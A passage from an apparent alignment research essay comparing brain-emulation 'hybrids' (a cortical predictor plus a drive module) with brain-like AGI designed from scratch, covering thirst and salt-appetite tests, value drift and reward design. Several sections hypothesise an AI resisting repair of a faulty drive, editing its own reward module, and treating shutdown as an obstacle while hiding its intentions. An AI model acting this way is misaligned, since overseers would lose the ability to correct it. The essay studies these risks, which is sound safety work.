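They think a good virtual animal is possible if its inputs and outputs correspond to real sensors and muscles, and if it makes predictions that laboratories can check. But they warn against assuming that a model must be a decent model of a cat because it looks and acts like one. Some people have already described such virtual animals as uploads.

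The same thing could happen in several places in a hybrid. Its builder might train the readout, the policy that chooses actions, a converter between the parts, or the predictor itself, and any of these could learn to compensate for an incorrect drive module. If the simulated mouse then drinks like a real one, that may be mainly because of the training.

### Deprivation and stimulation

According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the field has no standard way to evaluate its models, and it needs to test how they behave in a body and respond to controlled interference, as well as how well they predict activity. The grafts and the sphinx suggest ways to test a hybrid like this. In nearly all of these tests, the builder should fix every trained parameter beforehand and keep the test conditions out of the training data.

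The easiest test is to withhold water. Over a simulated day, the hybrid should become more willing to work for a drink, and its cortical activity should shift as a thirsty mouse's does. Once it has drunk enough, it should stop working for water. This is a weak test if the training data contained the same routine, so the builder should also make the simulated mouse thirsty in a new way, for example by raising the salt in its blood. Another variation would let the mouse taste water but remove it before it reached the blood. Drinking should then slow briefly and resume.

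A hybrid that passed would have a module that tracks the body's need, and a state signal that affects behaviour. Its internal workings could still be nothing like a mouse's. For example, the rule "drink whenever the deficit exceeds 0.5" might also pass.

The builder can learn more about the path from the module to the cortex through stimulation, by raising the thirst level directly without changing the simulated blood. The hybrid can then be compared with the sated mice in which Allen and colleagues stimulated thirst cells. It should lick about as often as those mice did, and activity should resemble the thirsty or sated state in the same cortical regions. If the builder used these recordings to design the state signal, a match would prove little, so stimulating at new strengths or during a different task would be a better test.

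The builder could then switch learning on and add a lever that pauses the stimulation. Real mice learn to press such a lever. If the hybrid licks when stimulated but never learns to press, its state signal works but its learning signal is faulty. This partial success would resemble that of the grafted hamsters, which had a daily rhythm of running but no hormone rhythms.

An emulated module should also pass a more detailed test, in which the builder silences one type of cell in the module and compares the effect with silencing the same type in an animal. Success with several cell types would be the best evidence that the module reproduces the causes of its outputs and not only the outputs. A hand-engineered module usually has no cell types to silence, so it can't be tested this way.

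### Removing the module, or attaching a wrong one

Guo and colleagues made sure that the host's own rhythm had gone before they tested a clock graft. The equivalent for a hybrid is to disconnect the thirst module and check that thirst disappears. If the simulated mouse still seeks water more eagerly after a day without it, the predictor or the policy is producing thirst itself. The builder should replace the module's signal with several constant levels in turn and check whether thirst still rises and falls. Testing only zero isn't quite enough, because zero may be the module's signal for satiety. Other abilities, such as recognising the water spout, should remain after the module is disconnected.

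If the hybrid passes this test, its thirst depends on the module, but the module could still be wrong because a crude rule would also pass.

The builder can also disconnect the cortical model and keep the drive module. Cats without a cortex could still eat and drink, so a faithful hybrid should still be able to drink in some simple way. A hybrid that can't drink at all without its cortical model probably lacks the direct paths from drives to muscles.

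Replacing the module is more informative than removing it. Ralph and colleagues could tell that the graft set the host's rhythm because the host took on the donor's period. A builder could likewise substitute a module in which thirst builds up twice as fast. If the original simulated mouse drinks every six hours, the altered one should drink about every three, without retraining. If its schedule hardly changes, something other than the module is setting it.

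The sphinx needs a second experiment with a wrong module, this time with retraining. The builder attaches a module that makes no sense, such as one whose output drifts up and down at random, and retrains all the connections with the same data and the same amount of effort. If this version matches the recorded mice as well as the original did, the original match was not evidence for the original module. If it does clearly worse, comparing behaviour can at least reveal a bad module. Testing several wrong modules would be safer than testing one, because training might compensate for some errors and not others.

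### Wanting salt for the first time

The value of a reward can also change suddenly. Byrnes's *Inner alignment in salt-starved rats* discusses a 2013 experiment in which Robinson and Berridge taught rats that one lever appeared before a squirt of sugar water into the mouth, and another before a squirt of extremely salty water. The rats approached the sugar lever and avoided the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium, which they had never been before. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it, although they had not tasted salt since the drugs took effect.

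A system that only stores how good each cue has been can't do this. Suppose its stored value for the salt lever is −1, and salt is now worth +1 because the body needs it. With a learning rate of 0.25, the stored value would rise to −0.5 after one squirt, −0.125 after two and about 0.16 after three. The system would avoid the lever until it had tasted the salt three times, whereas the rats needed no new tastes.

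A hybrid could manage it if its readout reported what was coming rather than how good it had been. Let z be 1 when the readout predicts a salty taste, and let h be the need for sodium, from 0 to 1. The drive module could then calculate the lever's value as

value = z(2h − 1)

This is −1 when the animal has plenty of sodium and +1 when it is severely short of it. The value changes as soon as h does, without any change to the connections. Byrnes explains the rats' behaviour similarly. He proposes that the learned part of the brain predicts the taste and the innate part assigns that taste its current value.

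For a fair test, the hybrid must never have been short of sodium during training, or its policy might have already learned the right response to that state. The builder should turn learning off and deliver no salt during the test. The sugar lever should stay attractive, and hunger without a sodium shortage should not draw the simulated animal to the salt lever.

Passing would show that information about a specific expected outcome reaches the drive module from the learned part, and that the module values it according to the body's present need. It would be weaker evidence that the cortical predictor matters, because the readout might have learned the link between lever and taste from very simple visual features. The builder could check this by replacing the predictor with a randomly connected network of the same size and retraining the readout. If the hybrid still went to the salt lever,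 the result would not depend on the recordings of the mouse's cortex.

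## Whether the combination would inherit human values

A hybrid could pass the salt test, and every thirst test, without caring about anyone. The hope that a human version would care depends on a further argument:

- A predictor trained on recordings of a person's cortex would contain the concepts and habits that the person had learned.
- A drive module with human-like drives would make roughly the same things matter to the hybrid as matter to people.
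- The two together would therefore have human-like motives.

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that human values informally break down into mammalian values, human cognition, and thousands of years of social and cultural change. In a hybrid, the drive module would supply the mammalian values, and the cortical model would carry whatever cognition and culture had added in one person. Sarma and Hay describe a different design, an AI that would start with mammalian goals and refine them by studying human literature, film and current events. They say that the cultural part of human values might arise in such a system, but not necessarily. A hybrid looks like an improvement because its cortical model would have some of the culture from the start.

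Anthropomorphic design, which means deliberately giving an AI important features of the human mind, is different from anthropomorphic bias, which means assuming that an AI will resemble people by default. Building a hybrid would be anthropomorphic design, but someone who concluded from its parts that it must have human motives could still be showing anthropomorphic bias.

### What the recordings would contain

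The recordings that the argument depends on don't exist. Scalp electrodes and brain scanners can't resolve individual neurons, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* predicts that single-cell coverage of large brains will remain limited for the foreseeable future. A predictor trained on recordings from mice would at best have a mouse's concepts, which presumably don't include human ones such as promising.

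Good human recordings would probably be enough for the model to learn common concepts such as promises and friends, since people think about them often, but rare situations would be harder to learn. If someone is seriously tempted to betray a friend for ten seconds in every thousand waking hours, a hundred hours of recording would have about a 10% chance of including such a moment. Even if it did, those ten seconds would make up 0.003% of the data, so a predictor that got them wrong would score almost the same as one that got them right. A laboratory could stage temptations, but volunteers who know they are being recorded may not behave as they would in private.

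The concepts may also be the part that needs brain data least. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo, points out that language models trained on human writing already have a rich model of human values and moral reasoning. Recordings would be more useful if they captured how a person acts on those concepts, for example by habitually telling the truth when a lie would be easier.

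### Habits and the drives that formed them

A habit depends on the rewards that keep it going. Take a donor, the person whose cortex the predictor copies, who helps strangers because it feels good. Let v be the value the donor's brain attaches to helping, and r the reward each time:

v ← v + 0.1(r − v)

In the donor, the reward r for helping was always 1, so the learned value v settled at 1. The hybrid starts with the same v, but its drive module gives a reward of only 0.4. If helping takes effort worth 0.5, the hybrid is at first as helpful as the donor. After 18 helpful acts, v drops below 0.5 and the hybrid stops helping. Someone who watched only the first ten of these would wrongly conclude that it had inherited the donor's kindness.

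Freezing the habits would prevent this, but it would also prevent the hybrid from learning new ones. The builder could instead try to match the donor's drives exactly, though nobody knows how to do that for social drives.

Even an exact match wouldn't settle whether the hybrid would inherit human values. Mineault and colleagues point out that genetically identical twins can have very different lives. Twins presumably start with much the same drives, and they grow up in human bodies among other people. A hybrid's experiences after training would differ from its donor's far more than one twin's differ from the other's. Human drives make it possible for a mind to become kind but don't ensure it, since some people become cruel.

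### Copying by distillation

A builder could avoid mismatched drives and habits by training one network to reproduce both from the same animal. Jacob Cannell defends this approach in his comment on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, using distillation, an established technique in which a network learns to reproduce another system's outputs.

He argues that a system's inputs and outputs indirectly encode the computation that connects them, so a network trained on enough informative examples can recover at least part of that computation. He thinks this already happens when companies train networks on pictures with human-written descriptions, because the networks partly distil the human visual system without any information about receptors or cell types. If the goal is a safe AI rather than a perfect copy, he sees no reason to study those details for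 their own sake.

Cannell would first train a simulated mouse on camera and sensor data. A second network would then learn to predict the first network's parameters from brain scans. Finally, he would merge the two so that the result could use whatever data were available about a particular animal. He says none of this strictly requires neuroscience, though knowing how the brain is organised would help the designer choose a good network.

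If this worked, a separate drive module would be unnecessary. It has a reasonable chance of working for short stretches of behaviour. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers a related case where a network learns from a detailed brain emulation instead of a living animal. Its author guesses that distilling the next few seconds of a person's responses would be affordable once the emulation existed, but is much less confident about distilling how thoughts, memories and beliefs change over months or years.

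Ten years of continuous recordings from one person contain about 10 million separate 30-second stretches but only ten separate years, so a network could learn a lot about how the person reacts to a rude remark and almost nothing about how years of rudeness would change them. An emulation, unlike a living person, could at least restart the same year under different conditions.

### Why useful substitutes are easier to find

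Critics of brain emulation research argue that a copy becomes less trustworthy with every gap that researchers fill by machine learning, and this objection can be raised against distillation.

The objection depends on it being easier to train a model to be useful than to be humanlike. Researchers can easily measure whether a substitute for the brain's learning rule lets a model learn a task, but it is much harder to measure whether the model learned it as a person would. Suppose researchers search 1,000 possible learning rules, and 50 of them let a model learn the task as well as people do, but only one of those 50 works as the human brain does. All 50 look equally successful, so a search that selects for performance has a 1 in 50 chance of picking the human one.

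Researchers could improve the odds by also requiring a rule to make human mistakes, forget at a human rate and respond to lack of sleep as people do. If only five of the 50 pass, the chance rises to 1 in 5. So the objection is weaker for a gap with plenty of human data around it, but remains strong for social drives and slow learning, where the data are poor. The objection also assumes that the substitute has to work as the human part does, which may be too strict. A different rule could be harmless if it led to the same values, but researchers would need a way to check that.

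### Human for thirty seconds

A model could quite plausibly match a person for 30 seconds and then drift, as the critics fear, because some brain processes take much longer than that. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and some short-lived changes in its connections last from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. Other changes in connection strength develop over minutes to hours, and connections form and disappear over days to weeks. A 30-second test covers only the fast processes, which are also the ones researchers understand best.

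A model with good fast processes and a flawed learning rule might therefore converse just as a human would, but remember the conversation slightly wrongly or attach slightly the wrong feeling to it. The next conversation would start from that altered state. These errors could also affect what the model experiences later. If it found one friend a little less rewarding than the donor did, it would spend less time with that friend and have fewer chances to correct the error.

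The drift may eventually stop. In the earlier example, the value of helping strangers fell from 1 towards 0.4 and would not have fallen below that. A real model could settle near human values or far from them, depending on how its errors interact, and a short test can't show which.

A builder could keep the model from drifting by restoring it to its original state every 30 seconds. One suggestion is to have many of these short-lived copies work together, each passing notes on its results to others, but the notes would then serve as memory. If a copy wrote "don't trust this person" without recording why, later copies might act on the warning for weeks, and no step in the process would correspond to the donor thinking it over.

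### Why a small error in a drive can last

An error in what a hybrid cares about may do more harm than an equally large error in what it predicts. Consider a hybrid that can keep something worth 10 to itself or give it to a neighbour who would gain 35. It gives if

w × (predicted gain) > 10

where w is how much it cares about the neighbour. With a human-like w of 0.3, the gift is worth 10.5, so the hybrid gives. If w is 10% too low, at 0.27, the gift is worth 9.45 and the hybrid keeps it. If w is right but the predicted gain is 10% too low, at 31.5, the gift is also worth 9.45, with the same result.

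The two hybrids start to behave differently after they see other people make similar gifts. The hybrid with the wrong prediction finds that the neighbours gain 35, and with a learning rate of 0.25, three such observations are enough to make it start giving. The hybrid with the wrong w already predicts 35, so the observations give it no reason to change. This hybrid would also have a reason to resist repair, since by its own standards the repair would make it swap something worth 10 for something worth 9.45.

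The contrast between errors in beliefs and errors in drives isn't always so clear. A hybrid that wrongly believed some group of people couldn't suffer might never look closely enough to discover its mistake. And an error in one drive matters less if other drives push in the same direction. For example, someone with slightly weak compassion may still behave well because they want approval.

Sarma and Hay add that slight deviations from human values have greater consequences as an agent becomes more capable. Their example is a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't understand what the pet means to the family, so it cooks the pet. They expect some warning in practice, because such a robot would probably behave oddly in other tasks first.

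Clinical evidence on this is only indirect. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* contrasts patients who can still think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue with people whose brains have undergone much subtler chemical changes. SSRI antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. The memo infers that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would resemble someone after long-term drug use, recognisably the same person but with changes in learning, emotional regulation and personality.

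These examples support the idea that fluent speech is a poor guide to whether the emotions are right, but they don't show that values are fragile. People who take SSRIs don't generally become indifferent to their children, so human motives can evidently survive some interference. The comparison is also uneven, because the effect of losing brain tissue depends heavily on its location. The woman who reports never having been angry or afraid is perhaps more relevant. She can evidently discuss fear without having felt it, which suggests that a person can have the concept without the drive. Better evidence would come from testing patients with damage confined to a drive circuit, both on what they know about other people's feelings and on how they treat people.

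### Whether human values would be good enough

Even a perfect copy would have human faults. Mineault and colleagues mention warfare, systematic bias, and frequent failures to cooperate across social boundaries. People also favour those who share their family, politics, gender or race, and rely on mental shortcuts that others can exploit. Choosing an exemplary donor might help, but Mineault and colleagues use Gandhi to show that this raises difficult questions about identity and values. They add that exceptional intelligence doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour.

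A donor who has behaved well has also done so under ordinary limits. Most people depend on others for food, company and protection, and can't do much harm before someone stops them. A powerful hybrid might have no such limits. Even critics of emulation research who would accept the risk of a true human copy describe such a copy as very powerful and cut off from humanity. This gap in power is a concern because very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

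Running the hybrid faster than a human brain would change its drives. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the maximum speed of a detailed human emulation at about five times real time, a rough estimate made with an AI model's help. A hybrid might run faster because it leaves out most of the biological detail. At five times human speed, eight hours without company while people slept would feel like 40. If loneliness built up in the hybrid's own time, the hybrid would regularly become lonelier than the donor ever had. The builder could slow that drive down, but its timing relative to the cortical model would then no longer match the donor's brain.

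Copying also removes the safeguard of needing different people to agree. Suppose an abuse of power requires ten people to agree, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten agree is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. Ten copies of one person in the same situation would mostly make the same decision, so the chance would be close to 1%. Real officials influence one another, so their chance of all agreeing is much higher than one in 10²⁰, but they still disagree more than copies would. A builder could use copies of different donors, which would require recordings from more people.

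Testing a hybrid for these weaknesses would require making it lonely or frightened to see how it behaves. If it hadn't really inherited those feelings, the test wouldn't reveal how a human-like mind behaves under pressure. If it had, the test might be cruel. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that AI development should avoid mistreating systems that merit moral consideration as well as creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity.

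### Choosing which properties to copy

Mineault and colleagues agree that simply replicating the human brain would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths. They propose copying only selected properties, such as the robustness of human perception, the capacity to cooperate, and the ability to work out what others think. They expect this to be easier when copying what the brain computes, or the method it uses, than when copying its cells. In a cell-by-cell model, researchers would have to find and steer the relevant mechanisms with interpretability tools, an approach that Mineault and colleagues call speculative.

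A hybrid's separate drive module seems to make it easier for a builder to select which human drives to include. In Byrnes's simplified compassion circuit, for example, spite comes from the negative value of f for enemies, so a builder could remove it by replacing every negative f with zero.

Removing spite could also affect behaviour that the builder wanted to keep. For example, a donor might step in when a bully picks on someone. The victim's relief gives a reward of 0.4, spiteful pleasure in the bully's discomfort adds 0.3, and the confrontation subtracts 0.5, for a total of 0.2. Without spite, the total is −0.1, so the hybrid would not step in. The builder could compensate by raising the reward for the victim's relief, but that would affect every other situation in which someone needed help.

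Choosing which properties of the brain to copy therefore requires knowing what each one does in combination with the others. Mineault and colleagues themselves say that it is very difficult to predict which properties are critical for safety, and that concentrating only on the more abstract levels could miss important details. Copying a whole person was attractive partly because it wouldn't require knowing which properties matter.

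A builder who selects which drives to include can also no longer claim to be copying a person. If a faithful copy of a donor were possible, the donor's decades of decent behaviour would be some evidence of how the copy would behave, at least in familiar situations. That evidence counts for much less once the builder has removed spite, strengthened compassion and slowed down loneliness. Nobody has ever lived with that set of drives, so there is no life history to show how such a mind develops.

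## Comparison with brain-like AGI designed from scratch

If a builder chooses the hybrid's drives and lets rewards reshape its cortical model, the result is close to brain-like AGI, the design the hybrid was supposed to improve on. Brain-like AGI is a general AI that would learn and form motives much as a brain does, without copying any particular brain. Nobody has built either design, so the comparison is between two plans.

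### A blank learner with a reward function

Byrnes revised his account of brain-like AGI in January 2026 and listed the main changes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that engineers have not yet invented. In outline, such a system starts with no knowledge and learns to predict its own sensory inputs, which gives it a model of the world. It uses this model to make plans. A second learned part, the value function, estimates how good each plan is, and the system acts on the plan it rates highest. A reward function then scores the result, and the value function changes to predict the score better.

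The programmers write the reward function, and a small change to it can have a huge effect. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the signs were swapped, the same program would become superhuman at losing. He guesses that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

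Byrnes sees two ways to decide what goes into the reward function. In the first, which he calls controlled AGI, the designers pick a goal, such as inventing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and try to make the system want exactly that. The second, the social-instinct route, adapts the innate drives behind human kindness. Its designers would trust the AGI because they understood the process that formed its motives, even if they couldn't list the motives. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he is more hopeful about this route because nature contains no example of a controlled AGI, but he recommends research on both.

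He has since proposed two drives for the social-instinct route in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's pleasure rewarding. He warns that this drive alone might lead a powerful AGI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward makes it rewarding when a friend or idol thinks well of you, and in people it grows into pride in being honest and respecting other people's wishes. He hopes this pride would restrain the sympathy.

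Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether pride would survive in an AGI much more powerful than the people around it. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, but a superintelligence could find lies that nobody would ever catch. On the other hand, people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can deceive or brainwash a cartoon character. The doubt applies equally to a hybrid with human drives, however accurately its builder copied them.

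### The two designs point by point

| | Designed brain-like AGI | Hybrid with a hand-engineered module | Hybrid with an emulated module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of concepts | Its own experience | Recordings of a cortex, then experience | Recordings of a cortex, then experience |
| Source of goals | A written reward function, shaped by experience | Written drives, plus habits left in the recordings | Copied drives, plus habits left in the recordings |
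| Fit between the parts | Good, because the parts learn together | Poor at first, because the parts have never worked together | Possibly good if both parts come from the same individual |
| Inspecting and editing | Readable reward function, unreadable world model | Readable drives, unreadable predictor that researchers can compare with a brain | As for the hand-engineered hybrid, but a cell-by-cell module is also hard to read |
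| Further learning | Continues, guided by the reward | Either frozen, or gradually reshaped by the written drives | Either frozen, or reshaped by drives that may support the recorded habits |
| Available tests | Behaviour in trial runs | Behaviour, deprivation, stimulation, and comparison with recorded activity | The same, plus silencing particular cell types |

The parts of an AGI designed from scratch would clearly fit together better than those of a hybrid. Its value function would develop alongside its world model, under the same reward that would continue to apply afterward. Developers would not have to find out whether the world model already represented thirst, or train readouts on a cortical model that had finished learning.

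The hybrid's advantage in concepts is smaller than it seems, because a designed AGI could learn them from human writing, as language models do. Any real advantage would come from the hybrid having the donor's habits.

A hand-engineered hybrid has the same weakness in its goals as the designed AGI, because programmers write the drives in both. Programmers have done poorly even on much easier problems. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to reward functions from leading publications on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them, even though driving has some agreed measures of success, such as arriving without a crash. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* reports that experts typically replace the true measure of success, which may give a reward only at the end of a task, with one that gives more frequent feedback, and then adjust it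 by trial and error. An emulated module avoids this weakness only if the copy is accurate.

Byrnes gives four reasons not to rely on interpretability, the study of what a trained network has learned, to catch mistakes in a brain-like AGI:

1. People may never understand some of what it knows, such as the unspoken rules of thumb of a charismatic salesperson.
2. There would be millions of entries to check. At 100 a day, one person would need 27 years for a million.
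3. The AGI would keep learning, so the entries would keep changing.
4. A company that kept pausing its AGI to check it might lose to a company that didn't.

A frozen hybrid avoids the third problem. It may also ease the first, since researchers could compare the activity behind a puzzling entry with recordings from a real cortex, and sometimes they will know what the animal was doing when the recordings were made. The designed AGI has no such recordings for comparison. But once the hybrid starts learning, its entries change too, and the old recordings become a worse guide to them.

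The hybrid's extra tests are also better at detecting differences from an animal than at detecting danger. To find out what an AGI will do with real opportunities, developers of either design would have to rely on what Byrnes calls the usual agent debugging loop. They train the agent, watch it, and if it does something they don't want, turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He expects the loop to work well for years and then fail suddenly. An agent good enough at planning will treat being turned off as an obstacle, and may hide its intentions until its developers can no longer stop it.

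Before then, developers can still draw the wrong conclusions from the loop if the test differs from the real world. In a comment under *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes mentions an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but not for people. Such an AI might pass every test in a simulated society.

### Two kinds of safety argument

Byrnes distinguishes an easy argument for trusting a machine with human-like drives from a hard one. The easy argument is that the machine is within the human range in every respect, so whatever we know about people applies to it. The hard argument requires a theory that Byrnes says nobody has written yet. It would explain how innate drives and life experience combine to produce moral feelings, so that designers could predict what a new combination would do.

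The easy argument doesn't apply to the hybrid, although the hybrid is attractive because it seems to come close to qualifying. It would have an unusual body or none, might run several times faster than a person, and would have drives that its builder had approximated or edited. Byrnes doubts that even his own social-instinct AGI would fall within the human range. He thinks a realistic hope is to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour.

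A hybrid's similarity to people may still be useful, because it could leave fewer differences to explain. If a hybrid differed from people in five known ways, a theory of it would need to cover those five differences and the ten possible pairs among them. For a designed AGI that differed in 50 ways, there would be 1,225 pairs. The theory for the hybrid could be much shorter, provided that its builder had found all the differences, but a trained connection can hide some of them, as in the sphinx.

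### When rewards replace the recordings

Byrnes doubts that raising an AGI in a loving human family, a popular suggestion, would make it safe. He notes that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that the stories often end in serious injury. Even with the right drives, he thinks, a childhood has limited influence on a system that keeps learning. Parents can shape how a child behaves at home, but after years in a distant city, an adult often adopts whatever habits suit them there.

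Like a childhood, a hybrid's recordings determine how the system starts, and its drives and surroundings shape it from then on. In the earlier example of helping strangers, the hybrid's value v starts at its donor's level of 1 and moves a tenth of the way towards the reward r after each helpful act. Suppose a designed AGI learns by the same rule but starts at 0. If both help repeatedly and get the same reward r each time, their values of v differ by 0.9ⁿ after n helpful acts. The difference falls to about 0.1 after 22 acts and about 0.01 after 44, when the recordings make almost no difference to how much the hybrid values helping.

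But the example assumes that both systems keep helping. Suppose helping takes effort worth 0.5 and the reward is 0.7, so each system helps only if v is above 0.5. The hybrid's v falls towards 0.7, so it keeps helping. The designed AGI expects nothing from helping, so it never tries it and never learns that the reward exceeds the effort. In this case the recordings make a lasting difference, because they determine what the system tries.

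This advantage has two limits. First, a recorded habit lasts only if the drives keep it worthwhile, and the earlier reward of 0.4 was too low to do so. Second, the programmers of the designed AGI could have it help strangers during training. Twelve supervised attempts at a reward of 0.7 would raise its v above 0.5, and it would then keep helping without supervision. The recordings therefore matter most for good habits that nobody would think to teach.

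Byrnes also acknowledges that a childhood can have permanent effects if an AGI takes irreversible actions soon after it, or rewrites its own code to protect its early desires. A hybrid might protect its donor's values in this way. People do something similar when their value function and reward function conflict. Many avoid addictive drugs that would be rewarding because they don't want to become addicts, and some opioid addicts take naltrexone, which in effect edits their reward function. A hybrid with a kind donor's habits and a badly written drive module might want to edit the module. Even if this turned out well, the builder would have lost control of the hybrid's goals.

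A builder could instead stop the reward training early, but this raises the same dilemma for an AGI's desires as for its readouts. Byrnes calls the two dangers over-sculpting and under-sculpting, and thinks stopping all such training at a set time is too crude.

A more selective method could be modeled on human compassion. On Byrnes's theory, the brain's learned detector of other people updates only when someone is physically present, but it still responds to the thought of someone absent. That would explain why most people don't gradually learn that it is fine to betray a friend who will never find out. A hybrid's builder could protect the donor's social habits by letting them change only during real contact with people. However, the builder would need to know which parameters hold those habits, and a network trained only to predict neural activity doesn't store them separately.

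Freezing everything would preserve what came from the recordings, but it would have a drawback that Byrnes describes for language models. He argues that they get their abilities mostly from imitating human writing, which helps make them well behaved but also makes it hard for them to work things out beyond what people already know. A frozen cortical predictor also imitates, though it imitates neurons instead of text. How much imitation limits a system is open to dispute, and a commenter on Byrnes's reward-design essay points out that language models are increasingly trained with reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also takes a system beyond imitation. If a hybrid becomes more capable through it, people will increasingly have to trust the hybrid as they would a designed AGI.

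### Useful parts before a trustworthy whole

Some critics of brain emulation research worry instead about what the research would produce along the way. They call any working piece of the brain's intelligence a partial brain emulation, even if it doesn't look like a brain or a person. It could be as small as a model of one neuron that stays accurate for weeks.

Suppose a trustworthy hybrid needs 20 components, and the first 12 are enough for a useful AI product. A company that wants only the product can stop at 12 and fill the gaps with machine learning. A project that wants the trustworthy hybrid needs all 20, including social drives and slow learning, which are probably among the last. The critics doubt that such a project could keep its early results secret until it finished. They concede that AI researchers seem to have taken little from neuroscience so far, but they attribute this to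 how little neuroscientists have worked out.

Today's cortical predictors don't seem very dangerous by this standard. They reproduce what a mouse's visual cortex does after it has learned, but they don't model how it learned. The risk would increase if a laboratory worked out the cortex's plasticity rule, because other developers could put that rule into a blank network of any size. A hybrid would need the same rule to keep learning as a brain does, so research on the most faithful hybrid would also give the most help to developers building brain-like AGI from scratch.

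Byrnes makes a related point about finished emulations in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He first imagines a "binary blob" that perfectly simulates one very smart and nice adult. Nobody understands the code, and changing random bits mostly just breaks it. He thinks this would be very good for safety, since people could run many fast copies and give them time to work out how to build a safe AGI.

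Byrnes then imagines an emulation that researchers built by working out how the brain functions, with code that uses sensible names such as "value function". They could use it in the same way. They could also train a new version with ten times as many neurons in the cortex, and replace its innate drives with a single drive to maximise a share price. Byrnes doubts that everyone would choose the safe option, because all sorts of people would experiment with the method if it were published. He expects competition to favour ruthless, selfish AGIs over generous ones in any case.

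A hybrid falls between the blob and the readable emulation. Its predictor is hard to read, so nobody could make it ten times larger and expect it to keep what it had learned. But its drives are easy to replace because they are in a separate module with known connections. A share-price drive would be easier to attach than compassion, because a program can look up a share price, while compassion requires a readout that can recognise suffering.

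### Where Bostrom's ranking places them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar concern in *Superintelligence* (2014). He tentatively preferred whole brain emulation to synthetic AI, which borrows little from the brain, and ranked neuromorphic AI last. Neuromorphic AI borrows parts of the brain's design, and Bostrom worried that people might build it without understanding it well enough to make it safe. He also worried that work on emulation might lead to neuromorphic AI.

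The hybrid and Byrnes's designed AGI are both neuromorphic on this definition, so the ranking doesn't favour either. It is still a reason against funding a hybrid as a step towards whole brain emulation, because development might stop at the hybrid and never reach emulation.

Some later writers remain hopeful about reaching emulation directly. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) discusses a plan by the researcher davidad, who thinks human uploads might be possible before 2040 with unlimited funding. The discussion's organiser suggests that an uploaded person might offer a better guarantee of good values than a language model, and that uploaded safety researchers could work much faster.

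The participants also describe how the plan could stall at a partial model. One fears endless parameter tuning, in which very good fits to flexible biological data hide a bad model and nobody knows what to study next. A project in that position would have spent a great deal of money on something that nearly worked, and would be under pressure to find a use for it.

Byrnes thinks that even a successful effort would gain little time. Once researchers understand the brain well enough to upload someone, he expects others to build brain-like AGI within a couple of years. He thinks it matters more which part of the brain researchers understand first.

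### Which part of the brain to study first

Byrnes argues that if researchers worked out how the cortex learns before they understood the hypothalamus and brainstem, they could build a capable AGI but wouldn't know how to give it compassion. They would have to make up a reward function, and the resulting motives could be quite alien. If they understood the drives first, they still couldn't build an AGI, because the drives don't supply intelligence, but they would have something to put in the reward function once they had the learning algorithm. A delay in understanding the cortex would also leave more time for safety research.

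In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes argues that mapping the brain's wiring would push research in the right direction. A map of the cortex mostly shows the connections that one animal ended up with after learning, which is indirect evidence of the learning algorithm. Researchers already have a huge literature on the cortex's structure, so another map would add little. A wiring map would be much more informative for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of specialised circuits that few people have traced, except where they relate to a disease such as obesity.

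Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, turn this into a funding proposal. They want the US government to spend $150 million over five years on complete wiring diagrams of five small mammals' brains:

- a male and a female laboratory mouse
- a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs
- a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and closer to primates
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies

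Comparing the maps might show which reward circuits mammals share and which go with a particular kind of social life. The maps would label cell types and the main neurotransmitters, so they would include some of the chemistry that ordinary wiring diagrams lack. Marblestone and Payne hope that AI developers could use the circuits to guide how they design rewards.

Marblestone and Payne's schedule is ambitious, with the first complete map of a mouse brain due after two years. They say that new microscopes and software could soon cut the cost of a map from about a billion dollars to about $30 million. In a 2023 comment on Byrnes's post, a software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of the fly brain called a complete mouse map within roughly a decade "somewhat optimistic", partly because people still had to correct the computer's tracing by hand. Methods have improved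 since then, but Marblestone and Payne have a stake in the outcome, because Payne runs an organisation that develops the technology and Marblestone co-founded its parent.

The choice of species is a more basic limitation. Byrnes suspects that the drives behind human social life differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so he would most like data from humans. Five brain maps of small mammals might show how a brain can make company rewarding, and a designer could borrow that principle, but the maps couldn't supply an emulated module for human guilt.

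The Princeton engineer also expected AGI to arrive by another route well before anyone emulates a brain. If so, changing the order in which neuroscientists study the brain can't prevent an AGI with alien motives, and studying drives would help only if the results also applied to other kinds of AI. Marblestone and Payne think they would, since developers already train AI systems with rewards. That is plausible for general lessons, such as using several competing rewards, but less likely for detailed circuits, which depend on having a brainstem and a body.

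All this favours starting work on a hybrid with the drive module. Results about drives would be useful for a hybrid, a designed AGI and medicine, and would reveal little about how to make a machine more intelligent. Better cortical predictors are also fairly harmless, as long as nobody extracts the learning rule.

### A predictor with no drives

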